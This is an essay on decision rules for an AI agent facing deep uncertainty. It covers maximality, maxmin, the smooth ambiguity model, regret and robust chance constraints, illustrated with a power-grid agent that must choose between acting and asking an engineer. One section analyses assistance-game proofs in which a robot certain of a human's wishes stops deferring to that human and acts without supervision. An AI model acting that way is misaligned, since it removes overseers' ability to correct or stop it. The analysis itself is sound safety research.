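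The argument against this starts from the claim that an action's effects over centuries and millennia matter far more than its immediate ones. Saving children's lives may enlarge the population, or shrink it if parents respond by having fewer children, and the studies disagree. A larger population may strain the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these effects could slightly change the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, so a tiny change in it can outweigh the direct benefit of the nets. Maximality permits a donation to either charity if the evidence is so poor that it leaves open at least one probability distribution on which the nets do more harm than good in the long run, a predicament philosophers call cluelessness.

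The argument works only if the set is wide enough to include such a distribution. Mogensen admits having no proof that a rational person's set must be that wide. Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual charity rankings, but knows of no decision theory that supports them while giving due weight to both the far future and the depth of our uncertainty about it.

Switching to E-admissibility might rule out Make-A-Wish. If bed nets look harmful on some distribution because they increase the population, then family planning programmes should look better than either bed nets or Make-A-Wish on that distribution. Make-A-Wish might then not be best on any distribution, even though no single alternative beats it on all of them. Mogensen doubts that this settles the matter, since family planning programmes may have unforeseen effects of their own.

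### Defences of maximality

DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible advice about ordinary goals. No plausible distribution makes it safer to wander blindly in the road than to use the pavement, so an agent that wants to avoid injury must use the pavement. If the rule gives little guidance to someone who cares impartially about all consequences for all time, the problem may be that the goal is too ambitious. This defence is weaker for the grid agent, whose goal is as ordinary as avoiding injury. Its models disagree because the change is new, so maximality still permits the dangerous act.

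DiGiovanni also warns against choosing beliefs because of the decisions they lead to. If the evidence leaves a question open, the fact that this is inconvenient is not evidence for any particular answer. This is a fair reply to someone who would narrow the set of probabilities just to reach a decision, but it does not show that maximality is the right way to act on the set.

Another complaint is that the rule wastes information. For a choice like the grid agent's, in which expected utility is linear in one unknown probability, only the two ends of the range matter, so removing the middle model would change nothing. Likewise, an agent whose probability for an event ranges from 0.45 to 0.65 may bet either way at even odds, although most of the range favours the event. An agent with a probability of exactly one half may also bet either way, so the extra detail seems to make no difference. The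 two agents do differ when someone slightly improves one bet, since only the agent at one half must then take it. But the imprecise agent is then merely free to ignore a small advantage, which hardly makes use of the lost information.

In the forum discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant argues that a forecaster who offers a range of 10 to 40 per cent should either combine the analysis into one number or state the conditions that lead to each end. Another replies that this is an objection to imprecise beliefs, not to maximality as a way of acting on them. DiGiovanni responds to the proposal for a single number by arguing that weighting the models usually raises the same difficulty as assigning the probabilities did. If conflicting considerations give no reason to favour one model, they often give no reason to choose exact weights either, and averaging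 with invented weights hides this.

The strength of this answer depends on where the weights come from. A 90 per cent weight that the grid agent derived from a long record of similar changes is evidence that maximality ignores, but the same weight should have much less influence if it came from the designers' first guess. The set itself has a related weakness. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that the boundary between plausible and implausible distributions is vague, and that the choice to include a distribution is most arbitrary near that boundary. These extreme distributions often determine what maximality permits.

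### The ambiguity dilemma

*The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024) measures one drawback of wide sets of probabilities by simulating players that bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player watches four tosses and may then bet on the fifth or abstain, which pays nothing. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, and a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, where δ is a random number between 0 and 1 that the player knows. So heads is the better bet whenever its probability is above δ. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Players remember all the tosses they have seen.

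One player, Stan, is a standard Bayesian that starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely and maximises its expected winnings. The imprecise players start with a wide set of priors and each follow one of nine decision rules. Radzvilas and colleagues report that Stan earned significantly more on average than the imprecise players. Some imprecise players matched Stan when the coin was not strongly biased, but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because people often recommend imprecise probabilities as the cautious choice.

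The cause was slow learning, which is easiest to see in an example from a follow-up study, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024). The imprecise players start with probabilities of heads ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, their range is still 0.2 to 0.984, while Stan's probability of heads is 0.93. If δ is 0.55, Stan bets on heads. A player that uses interval dominance values the same bet at anything from −0.35 to 0.434, so it cannot rule out any option and picks at random among heads, tails and abstaining.

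Such random choices arose in only about 77 of every 1,000 games, but they were costly. The interval-dominance player suffered net losses far more often than any other. The imprecise player with the highest earnings gave three-quarters of the weight to each option's best case. A more pessimistic player, which gave three-quarters of the weight to the worst case, avoided net losses almost as well as Stan. Much of the harm from leaving choices open therefore came from settling them at random.

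A wider set of probabilities represents ignorance better but slows the agent's learning and worsens its bets. Radzvilas and colleagues call this trade-off the ambiguity dilemma. In *Ambiguity coherence and performance*, Peden et al. examine Alpha Cut, a method that discards priors that predicted the evidence too poorly. They conclude that it does not combine a good treatment of ambiguity with coherence and good performance.

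The simulations suit Stan in ways that a catastrophe would not. The five biases are spread evenly, roughly as Stan's prior assumes. No bet can lose more than 1, and every game supplies new data. The grid agent has no comparable reason to trust its prior and may never see a second outcome. Still, an agent that makes many small, recoverable decisions would do badly if it kept a very wide set of probabilities for all of them.

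### Whether AI safety requires incomplete preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) that an AI system must allow for incomplete preferences if it is to remain under human supervision. Their argument uses the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the plan or switches the robot off.

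A robot that is certain of a human's wishes has no reason to defer to that human if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the human. Carrying it out is worth 0 on average, while deferring to a human who never errs is worth 5, because the human blocks the bad plan. If the human errs a tenth of the time, deferring is still worth 4. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, deferring to that same human is worth only 9, so the robot goes ahead without deferring.

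People can have incomplete preferences because their goals compete. Someone who cares about both speed and safety may find two options incomparable. If a questionnaire forces a choice, the person may weigh the goals differently on different days and give contradictory answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot which assumes a single utility function will mistake these contradictions for errors. If it is also certain of what the person wants, it will never defer. They recommend letting people report that options are incomparable and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. They then prove that deferring to a rational human is never dominated, meaning no other action is better by the robot's standards. They add that the usual method of training language models on human preferences has the same flaw as the questionnaire, because it makes annotators pick one of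 two answers.

The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Forced choices lead the robot to avoid supervision only if it is certain of the human's utility. A robot with some uncertainty may defer to the human even if it treats the contradictions as errors, as the 4 in the example shows. Incomplete preferences help, but the proof does not show that safety requires them.

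The guarantee that deferring is never dominated is also modest. Asking is not dominated in the grid example either, but maximality still permits the agent to act without asking. The guarantee holds only if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is always dominated, even with several utility functions. In the single-utility version of the game, any loss from communicating is enough to make a robot that is certain stop deferring, and the grid agent loses 4 by asking.

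The incompleteness in the proof comes from conflicting human values, while the grid agent's comes from unknown odds. Benavoli and colleagues treat the two separately and use ordinary Bayesian learning for the robot's beliefs. They acknowledge that their guarantees can fail when the robot and the human disagree about the state of the world.

### Choosing among permitted options

An agent that finds several options permissible still has to choose one. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose in two stages, first discarding inferior options and then applying a secondary criterion to the rest. For an agent that might cause a catastrophe, the secondary criterion can matter more than the first stage. In the grid example, maximality rules out only declining, and the secondary criterion determines whether the agent makes the change.

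The agent acts if it breaks the tie with its posterior average, because 7.2 is more than 6, but it asks if it compares worst cases. DiGiovanni suggests turning to moral considerations that do not depend on adding up all the consequences, such as constraints on harming people. Under a rule against exposing a region to an unassessed danger without anyone's approval, the grid agent would ask. Levi himself proposed preferring, among the E-admissible options, those that keep other E-admissible options open, and comparing worst cases only if that does not settle the choice.

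A simple version of Levi's idea is to take the reversible option whenever the set of probabilities permits several options. The grid agent can still make the change after asking, but it cannot undo the change after acting, so it asks. By the averaging agent's calculation, asking is worse than acting by 1.2. The rule requires only a judgment about which steps the agent could undo, not a probability for the catastrophe.

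The rule is so simple that it ignores the size of the stakes. If both the benefit of the change and the harm of a catastrophe were 100 times larger, acting would be worth 900 under the optimistic model, −1 under the middle one and −9,010 under the pessimistic one. If asking were still worth 6, the rule would choose asking, even though the posterior average for acting is 720. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the old software might fail while the engineer is considering the question, neither option keeps every choice open, and the agent needs another way to compare them.

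Breaking ties one decision at a time can also lose a guaranteed gain. Mogensen discusses a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga in which an agent knows it will be offered two bets in turn. The first pays $15 if an event does not happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not, so taking both guarantees $5. If the agent knows only that the event's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, maximality permits it to refuse each bet, and an agent that always breaks ties in favour of the safe option refuses both. It can avoid this mistake by applying maximality to whole plans before the first offer, since taking both bets is better than refusing both under every model.

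## The case for planning on the worst plausible model

An agent can settle the choices that maximality leaves open by judging each option by its worst expected utility. This is the maxmin rule. In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it its standard form, in which the agent has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions. The agent values an option f at

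V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], over all p in C

and chooses the option with the highest value. It assesses each option under whichever distribution is least favourable to that option, so two options may face different distributions.

In the power-grid example, the maxmin value of acting is −90.1, its value under the pessimistic model. Asking the engineer is worth 6 and declining is worth 0, so the agent asks. The maxmin agent would accept a loss of up to 10 from the delay in involving the engineer, while the averaging agent would accept at most 2.8. If the loss were greater than 10, the maxmin agent would decline to make the change.

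*Objective and Subjective Rationality* relates maxmin to the comparisons behind maximality. It calls choosing f over g "objectively rational" if f is at least as good under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if f's minimum expected utility is at least as high as g's. Both standards can use the same set of distributions. In the grid example, neither acting nor asking is objectively rational against the other, and only asking is subjectively rational. Maxmin can therefore produce a decision when the evidence alone does not dictate one.

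### Two axioms about mixtures

Gilboa and Schmeidler keep Savage's requirement that the agent be able to compare any two options but drop the sure-thing principle. They replace it mainly with two axioms about mixtures of options.

Suppose a fault lies on either the northern or the southern line of the grid, and the chance that it lies in the north could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Sending the whole repair crew north is worth 10 if the fault is there and 0 if it isn't. Sending the crew south has the opposite results. Splitting the crew equally is worth 5 wherever the fault is. (Formally, a mixture is a lottery that gives an even chance of each option's result, which is also worth 5 here.)

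Under the uncertainty aversion axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two options must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one. An agent with a single probability always satisfies this. It is indifferent between north and south only if it thinks they are equally likely, and then north, south and the split are all worth 5. A maxmin agent values north and south at 2 each but the split at 5, because the split is a hedge.

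Under certainty independence, mixing two options, in the same proportion, with the same *constant* outcome must not change their ranking. The independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is stronger because it covers mixtures with any third option. Suppose a maxmin agent prefers a sure 3 to sending the crew north, which it values at 2. If we mix each option half and half with a sure 4, the values become 3.5 and 3, and the ranking stays the same. If we mix them with sending the crew south instead, the northern plan becomes the even split, worth 5, while the sure 3 becomes a gamble worth only 2.5 in the worst case. The ranking reverses because sending people south offsets the danger of sending people north but adds danger to a sure 3. This reversal violates full independence but not certainty independence.

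Certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, together with the standard axioms, imply maxmin, though neither involves worst cases. Certainty independence means that if every utility of an option doubles, or rises by 5, so does the option's value. Uncertainty aversion means that a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that any valuation that has these properties and never falls when an option improves is the minimum of a family of ordinary expectations, one for each probability distribution in the set C.

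The usual objection to paying for known odds is Raiffa's coin toss, which turns a bet on the unknown urn into an even chance. Heal and Millner reply that this depends on the symmetry of the urn, which few real decisions share. The grid agent cannot use it, because tossing a coin to decide between acting and asking would be worth −42 under the pessimistic model, much worse than asking.

Heal and Millner also argue that people should judge axioms by what they imply. They find the sure-thing principle hard to fault on its own, but object to what Savage's axioms together require of an analyst with poor information. They compare Savage's system to Euclid's geometry, which remained useful after mathematicians developed geometries without the parallel postulate. The comparison shows that giving up an obvious-seeming axiom can be fruitful, but not that maxmin is the right replacement.

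### Softer versions of the rule

The simplest way to soften maxmin is to put a weight α on an option's worst expected utility and the rest on its best. Economists call this alpha-maxmin. The grid agent then values acting at

−90.1α + 8.999(1 − α) = 8.999 − 99.1α

which is more than 6 only if α is below about 3 per cent. An agent that gave the worst case a twentieth of the weight would value acting at 4 and would ask. Alpha-maxmin is therefore hardly softer than maxmin when one of the extremes is a catastrophe. It also ignores every model between the extremes, along with the agent's posterior.

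Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses the posterior. The agent calculates the option's expected utility under each model, transforms it with an increasing function φ, and averages the results:

V(f) = Σ wᵢ φ(EUᵢ(f))

If φ is a straight line, this is the averaging rule. If φ is concave, an expected utility below the average under one model counts for more than one equally far above it under another, so the agent dislikes disagreement among its models, just as a person with a concave utility of money dislikes financial risk.

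The smooth model represents an agent's beliefs with the weights and its attitude to ambiguity with φ. A maxmin agent's set of models reflects both, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji point out in an earlier version of the paper (2002). If the set lacks the pessimistic model, an observer can't tell whether the agent has evidence against that model or just minds ambiguity less.

A convenient choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where the coefficient a measures ambiguity aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues proved that, among ambiguity-averse agents, only those with this exponential form never change their ranking of two options when both gain the same amount of utility in every state. Converted back into ordinary utility, the value of an option is

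−(1/a) ln Σ wᵢ e^(−a·EUᵢ)

With a coefficient of 0.01, the sum for acting is 0.9 × 0.914 + 0.09 × 1.000 + 0.01 × 2.462, or about 0.937, which makes acting worth about 6.5. That is more than 6, so the agent acts. With a coefficient of 0.02, acting is worth about 5.1, so the agent asks. The agent switches from acting to asking at a coefficient of about 0.014.

This rule answers the complaint that averaging treats a well-tested grid like a poorly understood one. On the well-tested grid, acting is worth 7.2 for any coefficient because the models agree. An agent with a coefficient of 0.02 would therefore make the change there and ask on the other grid, even if it had to choose immediately and only once.

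### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent arrived at a similar formula by a different route. Their agent has a reference distribution q that it does not fully trust. An imaginary opponent chooses another distribution p to make the agent's option look as bad as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from q:

V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + θR(p‖q) }, over all p

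R is relative entropy, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when p equals q and grows as they diverge. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets θ as the agent's trust in its reference distribution, q. A high θ heavily penalises departures from q, so the agent comes close to maximising expected utility under q.

If the opponent's target is the grid agent's posterior, this rule is the same as the exponential smooth model. The opponent picks new weights vᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

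Σ vᵢ EUᵢ + θ Σ vᵢ ln(vᵢ/wᵢ)

At the minimum, moving a little weight from one model to another must not change the total, so EUᵢ + θ ln(vᵢ/wᵢ) must be the same for every model. Each vᵢ is therefore proportional to wᵢ e^(−EUᵢ/θ). Putting these weights into the formula gives −θ ln Σ wᵢ e^(−EUᵢ/θ), which is the smooth value with a = 1/θ.

When θ is 100, for instance, the opponent raises the pessimistic model's weight from 1 per cent to 2.6 per cent. This lowers the expected utility of acting from 7.2 to 5.5. The penalty adds back about 1, so the total is 6.5, the same as before.

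| Ambiguity aversion a | Penalty θ | Pessimistic model's weight after the opponent's change | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | unlimited | 1% | 7.2 | act |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.6% | 6.5 | act |
| 0.02 | 50 | 6.7% | 5.1 | ask |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.4% | −44.1 | ask |
| unlimited (maxmin) | 0 | 100% | −90.1 | ask |

Strzalecki proved that the match holds only when the penalty rule measures distance by relative entropy and the curve is exponential. He also describes a broader family of rules in which the opponent may face any schedule of penalties. Maxmin is the member of this family in which the penalty is zero for distributions inside the set and infinite for all others.

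QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* describes a version that replaces the penalty with a limit. The opponent may choose any distribution within a fixed relative entropy of the reference, without penalty. If the limit let the opponent raise the pessimistic model's weight to 2.6 per cent, as it did when θ = 100, acting would be worth 5.5, with no penalty to add back, and the agent would ask.

The agent's caution depends heavily on what the opponent can alter. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, distinguish a penalty on changes to the weights over models from a penalty on changes to the probabilities of outcomes. Under the second penalty, the opponent can raise the chance of catastrophe directly from its average of 0.00028. With θ still at 100 and a loss of 10,000, the opponent pushes the chance almost to 1, and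 acting is worth about −9,200. The value would be the same on the well-tested grid because only the average probability enters the calculation, so the agent's extreme caution is not a response to disagreement among its models.

The coefficient also depends on the scale of utility. If every utility in the example were ten times larger, an agent with a coefficient of 0.01 would choose as if its coefficient were 0.1, and so would ask. Strzalecki suggests measuring a person's coefficient by how much they would pay to bet on Ellsberg's known urn instead of the unknown one. Designers of an artificial agent would have to choose the number themselves, and changing it from 0.01 to 0.02 is enough to change what the grid agent does.

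### Choices that the standard models rule out

The main evidence that people follow rules like these comes from Ellsberg's urns, and an experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues weakens that evidence. The subjects planned a bet for each of the four possible pairs of draws from the unknown urn. A maxmin agent that ruled out no mix of colours could plan to always bet on the colour of the first ball, which guarantees at least an even chance of winning. Every plan that includes the 49 per cent bet on white guarantees a lower chance.

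Eighteen of the 27 subjects chose a plan that some other plan beats for any mix containing both colours. Maxmin, the smooth model, the penalty rule and the standard rules for incomplete preferences all exclude such plans. The other nine subjects chose plans that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser could also choose. Nobody chose a plan that only a standard ambiguity-averse agent would choose.

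Confusion is one possible explanation, since planning for four contingencies is harder than answering Ellsberg's original question. But 15 of the 17 subjects who planned to bet on white after either mixed pair said they would also have bet on white without seeing any draws, compared with only two of the nine whose plans fitted expected utility. The same impulse therefore probably explains both answers. With so few subjects, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of excluded plans runs from 46 to 83 per cent, but even the lower end is well above zero.

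Kuzmics and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jabarian and Lazarus in which subjects won if two balls drawn from the same urn, with the first put back, had the same colour. An evenly mixed urn gives a chance of exactly one half, and any other mix gives a better chance, so the unknown urn can't be worse. Yet 55 per cent of subjects chose the known urn. People seem to avoid unknown odds even when doing so gives them no protection. The claim that careful people already follow maxmin therefore adds little to the case for it, which has to rest on whether its advice is good.

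### Ignoring how plausible the worst case is

Maxmin uses a model's plausibility only to decide whether the model belongs in the set. If new evidence cut the pessimistic model's weight from 1 per cent to one in a million but left it in the set, the maxmin agent would still value acting at −90.1. A smooth agent with a coefficient of 0.02 would raise its value for acting from 5.1 to 8.1 and act. If someone added a model with a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the maxmin value would fall to about −5,000, however little support that model had. Researchers who build learning agents on maxmin therefore need a rule for dropping models as evidence comes in.

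The agent may also give up a lot of expected utility for a slightly better worst case. Suppose it cannot ask or decline, and its only alternative to acting is a controlled blackout with a certain utility of −90. Under maxmin, it chooses the blackout because the worst case for acting is −90.1. The averaging agent values acting at 7.2, so by its calculation the blackout gives up about 97 units of utility to improve the worst case by 0.1.

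Maxmin planning can also make information worthless. The audit that identifies the true model is worth 1.5 to the averaging agent. It is worth nothing to a maxmin agent that evaluates the whole plan in advance, because in the worst case auditing before choosing is worth 6, the same as asking without an audit. This is so even though the audit would probably show that the change was safe.

A supporter of maxmin can answer that if the 1 per cent is a guess, so is the 7.2. As with maximality, the strength of this answer depends on where the weights came from. The smooth model is a compromise that uses the weights but gives extra influence to the models under which the option does badly.

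### When waiting is dangerous too

The grid agent gives up little by being cautious because asking carries no danger. Suppose instead that the old software might fail while the engineer considers the question. If the chance of that is q, and the failure would be just as catastrophic, asking is worth 6 − 10,006q. The agent then has to compare the worst plausible value of q with the worst plausible danger of acting.

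If the highest plausible q is 0.009, asking is worth −84 and the agent asks. If it is 0.01, asking is worth −94 and the agent makes the irreversible change. A difference of 0.001 between two speculative numbers reverses the decision, even if the agent thinks both extremes very unlikely. If the set is wide enough to include certain catastrophe for each step, both are worth −10,000 and maxmin gives no reason to choose one over the other.

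The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If regulators must block anything that might cause serious harm, they must also block many of their own regulations, because these also create dangers. The principle then forbids every option, including doing nothing. Maxmin usually avoids this problem because it ranks the options, but the ranking may depend on which side has the more alarming hypothesis.

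More aversion to ambiguity therefore doesn't always mean more precaution. Heal and Millner explain that, in the smooth model, greater aversion gives more weight to the models with the lowest expected utility. This increases precaution if precaution does the most good under those models, and reduces it if precaution does the least good there. In the climate policy studies they review, ambiguity aversion usually favours cutting emissions, but the size of the effect varies widely. One study found a substantial effect if damage rises steeply with temperature, while another, with tipping points at unknown temperatures, found only a small increase in the best carbon tax.

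A danger that the agent can't influence can perversely lead it, under maxmin, to take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the agent adds a fourth model, in which a storm gives the grid a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe whatever the agent does. Under this model, acting is worth −490.5 and asking −494.3. These are now the worst cases for the two options, so the agent makes the change without asking to avoid the delay, even though the pessimistic model is still in its set.

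One reply is to compare options by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option under the same model. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule Savage discussed as minimax loss. The storm then matters little, because it harms both options almost equally.

| World model | Value of acting | Value of asking | Regret from acting | Regret from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
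| Optimistic | 8.999 | 6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Middle | −0.01 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | −90.1 | 6 | 96.1 | 0 |
| Storm | −490.5 | −494.3 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Figure that decides | −490.5 | −494.3 | 96.1 | 3.8 |

Acting could be worse than asking by 96.1, while asking could be worse than acting by only 3.8, so the agent asks. This seems the better decision. But considering regret helps little if the old software is dangerous only when the new software is safe, because the agent then switches from asking to acting once q exceeds about 0.0093, almost the same point as under maxmin.

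Regret also depends on options that the agent rejects. Suppose the agent could install a more aggressive version of the change, worth 200 under the optimistic model, −1,000 under the pessimistic one, and no more than acting under the others. The agent would reject this version because its largest regret is 1,006. But adding the option makes the largest regret 191 for acting and 194 for asking, so the agent now acts instead of asking.

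Another reply limits maxmin to the cases that suit it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted John Rawls's conditions for maximin, which applies the same idea to outcomes instead of expected utilities. Maximin is appropriate only when the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threatened outcomes must be realistic. Sunstein also accepts a role for maximin against catastrophes of unknown probability, as long as regulators consider the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates.

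The original grid example nearly meets Gardiner's conditions. Asking guarantees 6, while acting can yield at most 4 more and may end in catastrophe. Whether the agent has reliable probabilities depends on where its posterior weights came from. The blackout example doesn't meet the conditions, because a sure loss of 90 is a lot to give up for the guaranteed minimum. The example with failing old software doesn't meet them either, because asking no longer guarantees an acceptable result. Gardiner's argument then gives the agent no reason to prefer the option with the slightly better worst case.

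## The case for capping the worst-case probability of harm

Maxmin can reverse a decision because one speculative worst case is slightly worse than another. Engineers often avoid such comparisons by setting a limit on the probability of failure and looking for the best design within it. An agent can likewise discard every option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds the limit under any of its plausible models, then pick the best of the rest.

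### Ordinary and robust limits

A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of harm stay below a stated limit ε. With a single probability distribution P, the agent's problem is:

maximise EU(a), subject to P(harm if a) ≤ ε

A limit of zero would forbid any action that could cause harm. Designers usually accept a small positive limit to balance caution against performance (Kandel and Moura, 2020, *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data*).

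A distributionally robust chance constraint applies the same limit to every distribution in the set of plausible models C:

maximise EU(a), subject to P(harm if a) ≤ ε for every P in C

The agent only has to check the distribution that makes harm most likely.

Suppose the limit for the grid agent is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The agent's average probability of catastrophe is 0.00028, so the ordinary constraint allows the change, and the agent makes it because 7.2 is more than 6. The robust constraint also applies to the pessimistic model, whose probability of 0.01 is twenty times the limit, so the agent can't make the change and asks the engineer instead. Dropping the pessimistic model wouldn't change the result, because the middle model's probability of 0.001 is also above the limit.

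A cap avoids Weitzman's problem of putting a value on the catastrophe, because a limit of 1 in 2,000 requires only a definition of catastrophe. An ordinary cap also resists fanaticism, as long as the agent leaves the catastrophe out of the quantity it maximises. A far-fetched model with a weight of one in a trillion can add at most one in a trillion to the average probability of 0.00028, however large the loss it describes. A robust cap lacks this protection if the set includes the far-fetched model.

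### When only the mean and variance are known

Engineers usually have measurements rather than a list of models, so they define a set of every distribution that shares certain features with the data or lies close to it. The simplest such set contains every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation.

Suppose a power grid fails if the load on a line exceeds the line's capacity, and engineers want to set that capacity k standard deviations above the mean load. If the load follows a bell curve, a k of 3.3 reduces the probability of failure to 0.0005. If they know nothing about the shape of the load's distribution, they need Cantelli's inequality to bound the probability of failure.

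Let Y be the load minus its mean, and let σ be its standard deviation. For any positive number c, if Y is at least kσ, then (Y + c)² is at least (kσ + c)². By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level. The mean of (Y + c)² is σ² + c², so:

P(Y ≥ kσ) ≤ (σ² + c²) / (kσ + c)²

This is true for every positive c. The right-hand side is smallest when c = σ/k, which gives:

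P(Y ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For this bound to equal 0.0005, k² must be 1,999, so k is 44.7. A line with a mean load of 60 megawatts and a standard deviation of 1 megawatt would need a capacity of 63.3 megawatts if the load followed a bell curve and 104.7 megawatts under the robust constraint.

No smaller margin is enough, because one distribution in the set reaches the bound exactly. Under it, the load is 44.7 standard deviations above the mean with probability 0.0005 and otherwise sits about 0.02 standard deviations below the mean. An operator would see an almost constant load until the surge that destroyed the line. Few engineers would believe this of a line that serves thousands of households. Requiring the distribution to have a single peak excludes this case, but still leaves a required margin of about 30 standard deviations.

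### Staying close to a reference distribution

Engineers can also define the set as a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. The way they measure distance affects how strict the constraint is.

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the grid agent uses its average distribution as the reference, the ball of radius d around it includes a distribution with a 0.00028 + d chance of catastrophe. A limit of 0.0005 on that chance therefore allows a radius of at most 0.00022. It would take tens of thousands of trials to distinguish probabilities that close.

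A ball can instead restrict likelihood ratios, so that no event is more than M times as probable as it is under the reference. The grid agent's limit then allows M to be at most 0.0005/0.00028, or about 1.79. The pessimistic model's probability is 36 times the average, so the agent can act only if both balls exclude that model.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, explain why the choice of distance matters when the limit is low. They calculate the stricter limit that the reference distribution must meet so that every distribution in the ball meets the original limit, ε. For a total-variation ball of radius d, the stricter limit is ε − d, which falls to zero once d reaches ε. For a likelihood-ratio ball, it is ε/M, where M is the largest likelihood ratio the ball allows, and this stays above zero for any positive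 ε.

They compared five distances on 25 bell curves, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they found the reference distribution with the smallest ball that covered all 25 curves. They then calculated the stricter limit that corresponds to an original limit of 0.01.

| Distance | Size of the ball | Limit that the reference must meet |
|---|---|---|
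| Likelihood ratio | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Relative entropy | 0.19 | 0 |
| Hellinger | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0 |

A limit of zero rules out every option that has any chance of harm under the reference distribution. The limit is zero because a ball that contains the 25 curves also contains many stranger distributions. For instance, a total-variation ball of radius 0.24 contains a distribution that gives a very rare harm a probability of about 0.24.

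The likelihood ratio does well here partly because the reference curve can be wide. Heinlein and colleagues needed a standard deviation of 2.03, larger than that of any of the 25 curves, because the ratio grows without limit if another distribution has a heavier tail than the reference. For an unfamiliar catastrophe, the weight of the tail is often unknown. A likelihood-ratio ball also excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under the reference.

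### Wasserstein balls

That restriction is serious if the reference consists of past measurements with equal weights, because every value that nobody has measured then has a probability of zero. Balls based on relative entropy usually have the same restriction. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) shows the effect on an engineer estimating the load that a line exceeds with probability ε. If none of the N measurements is that high, every distribution in the ball gives an estimate that is too low. The chance of a high enough estimate is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N, whatever the radius. When ε is 0.0005, 100 measurements give a chance of at most 5 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 6,000.

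A Wasserstein ball can include values outside the data. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability, where the cost is the amount moved times how far it moves. An imaginary opponent who wants to make harm as likely as possible would spend this budget on the measurements closest to the unsafe region. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a ball of radius θ, the robust chance constraint is therefore equivalent to:

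(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances to the unsafe region) ≥ θ

In words, moving a fraction ε of the data into the unsafe region must cost at least the whole budget.

Suppose an operator has measured a line's load ten times and found it 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 and 20 megawatts below capacity. If the limit on the probability of overload is 0.2, the constraint depends on the two smallest distances. Their sum, 5, divided by the ten measurements is 0.5, so the constraint holds for any radius up to 0.5 megawatts. With a radius of 0.7, the opponent can move the measurements by a total of 7 megawatts. Moving the two closest to capacity uses 5, and the remaining 2 is enough to move two-fifths of the third measurement's probability weight. The worst-case probability of overload is then 2.4/10, or 0.24, which is above the limit. Lowering every load by 1 megawatt would raise the sum of the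 two smallest distances to 7 and satisfy the constraint.

Very low limits are much more demanding. At a limit of 0.0005 with fewer than 2,000 measurements, εN is less than one, so only the measurement closest to the unsafe region counts. Its distance from that region must be at least 2,000 times the radius, so even a radius of 0.01 megawatts requires a clearance of 20 megawatts. Engineers have formulas for choosing the radius from the amount of data, but the required clearance depends heavily on the radius they choose.

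The method also needs a meaningful measure of how far an outcome is from disaster. Load provides one, but the grid agent's models have only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. If the agent's designers set the distance between them at 1, the Wasserstein ball becomes a total-variation ball, and the largest permitted radius is again 0.00022.

### Conditional value-at-risk as a substitute

Chance constraints can be hard to compute. Chen and colleagues rewrite theirs in a form that standard solvers can handle, but its yes-or-no variables can make large cases slow to solve. They cite a proof by Xie and Ahmed that one class of these problems is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

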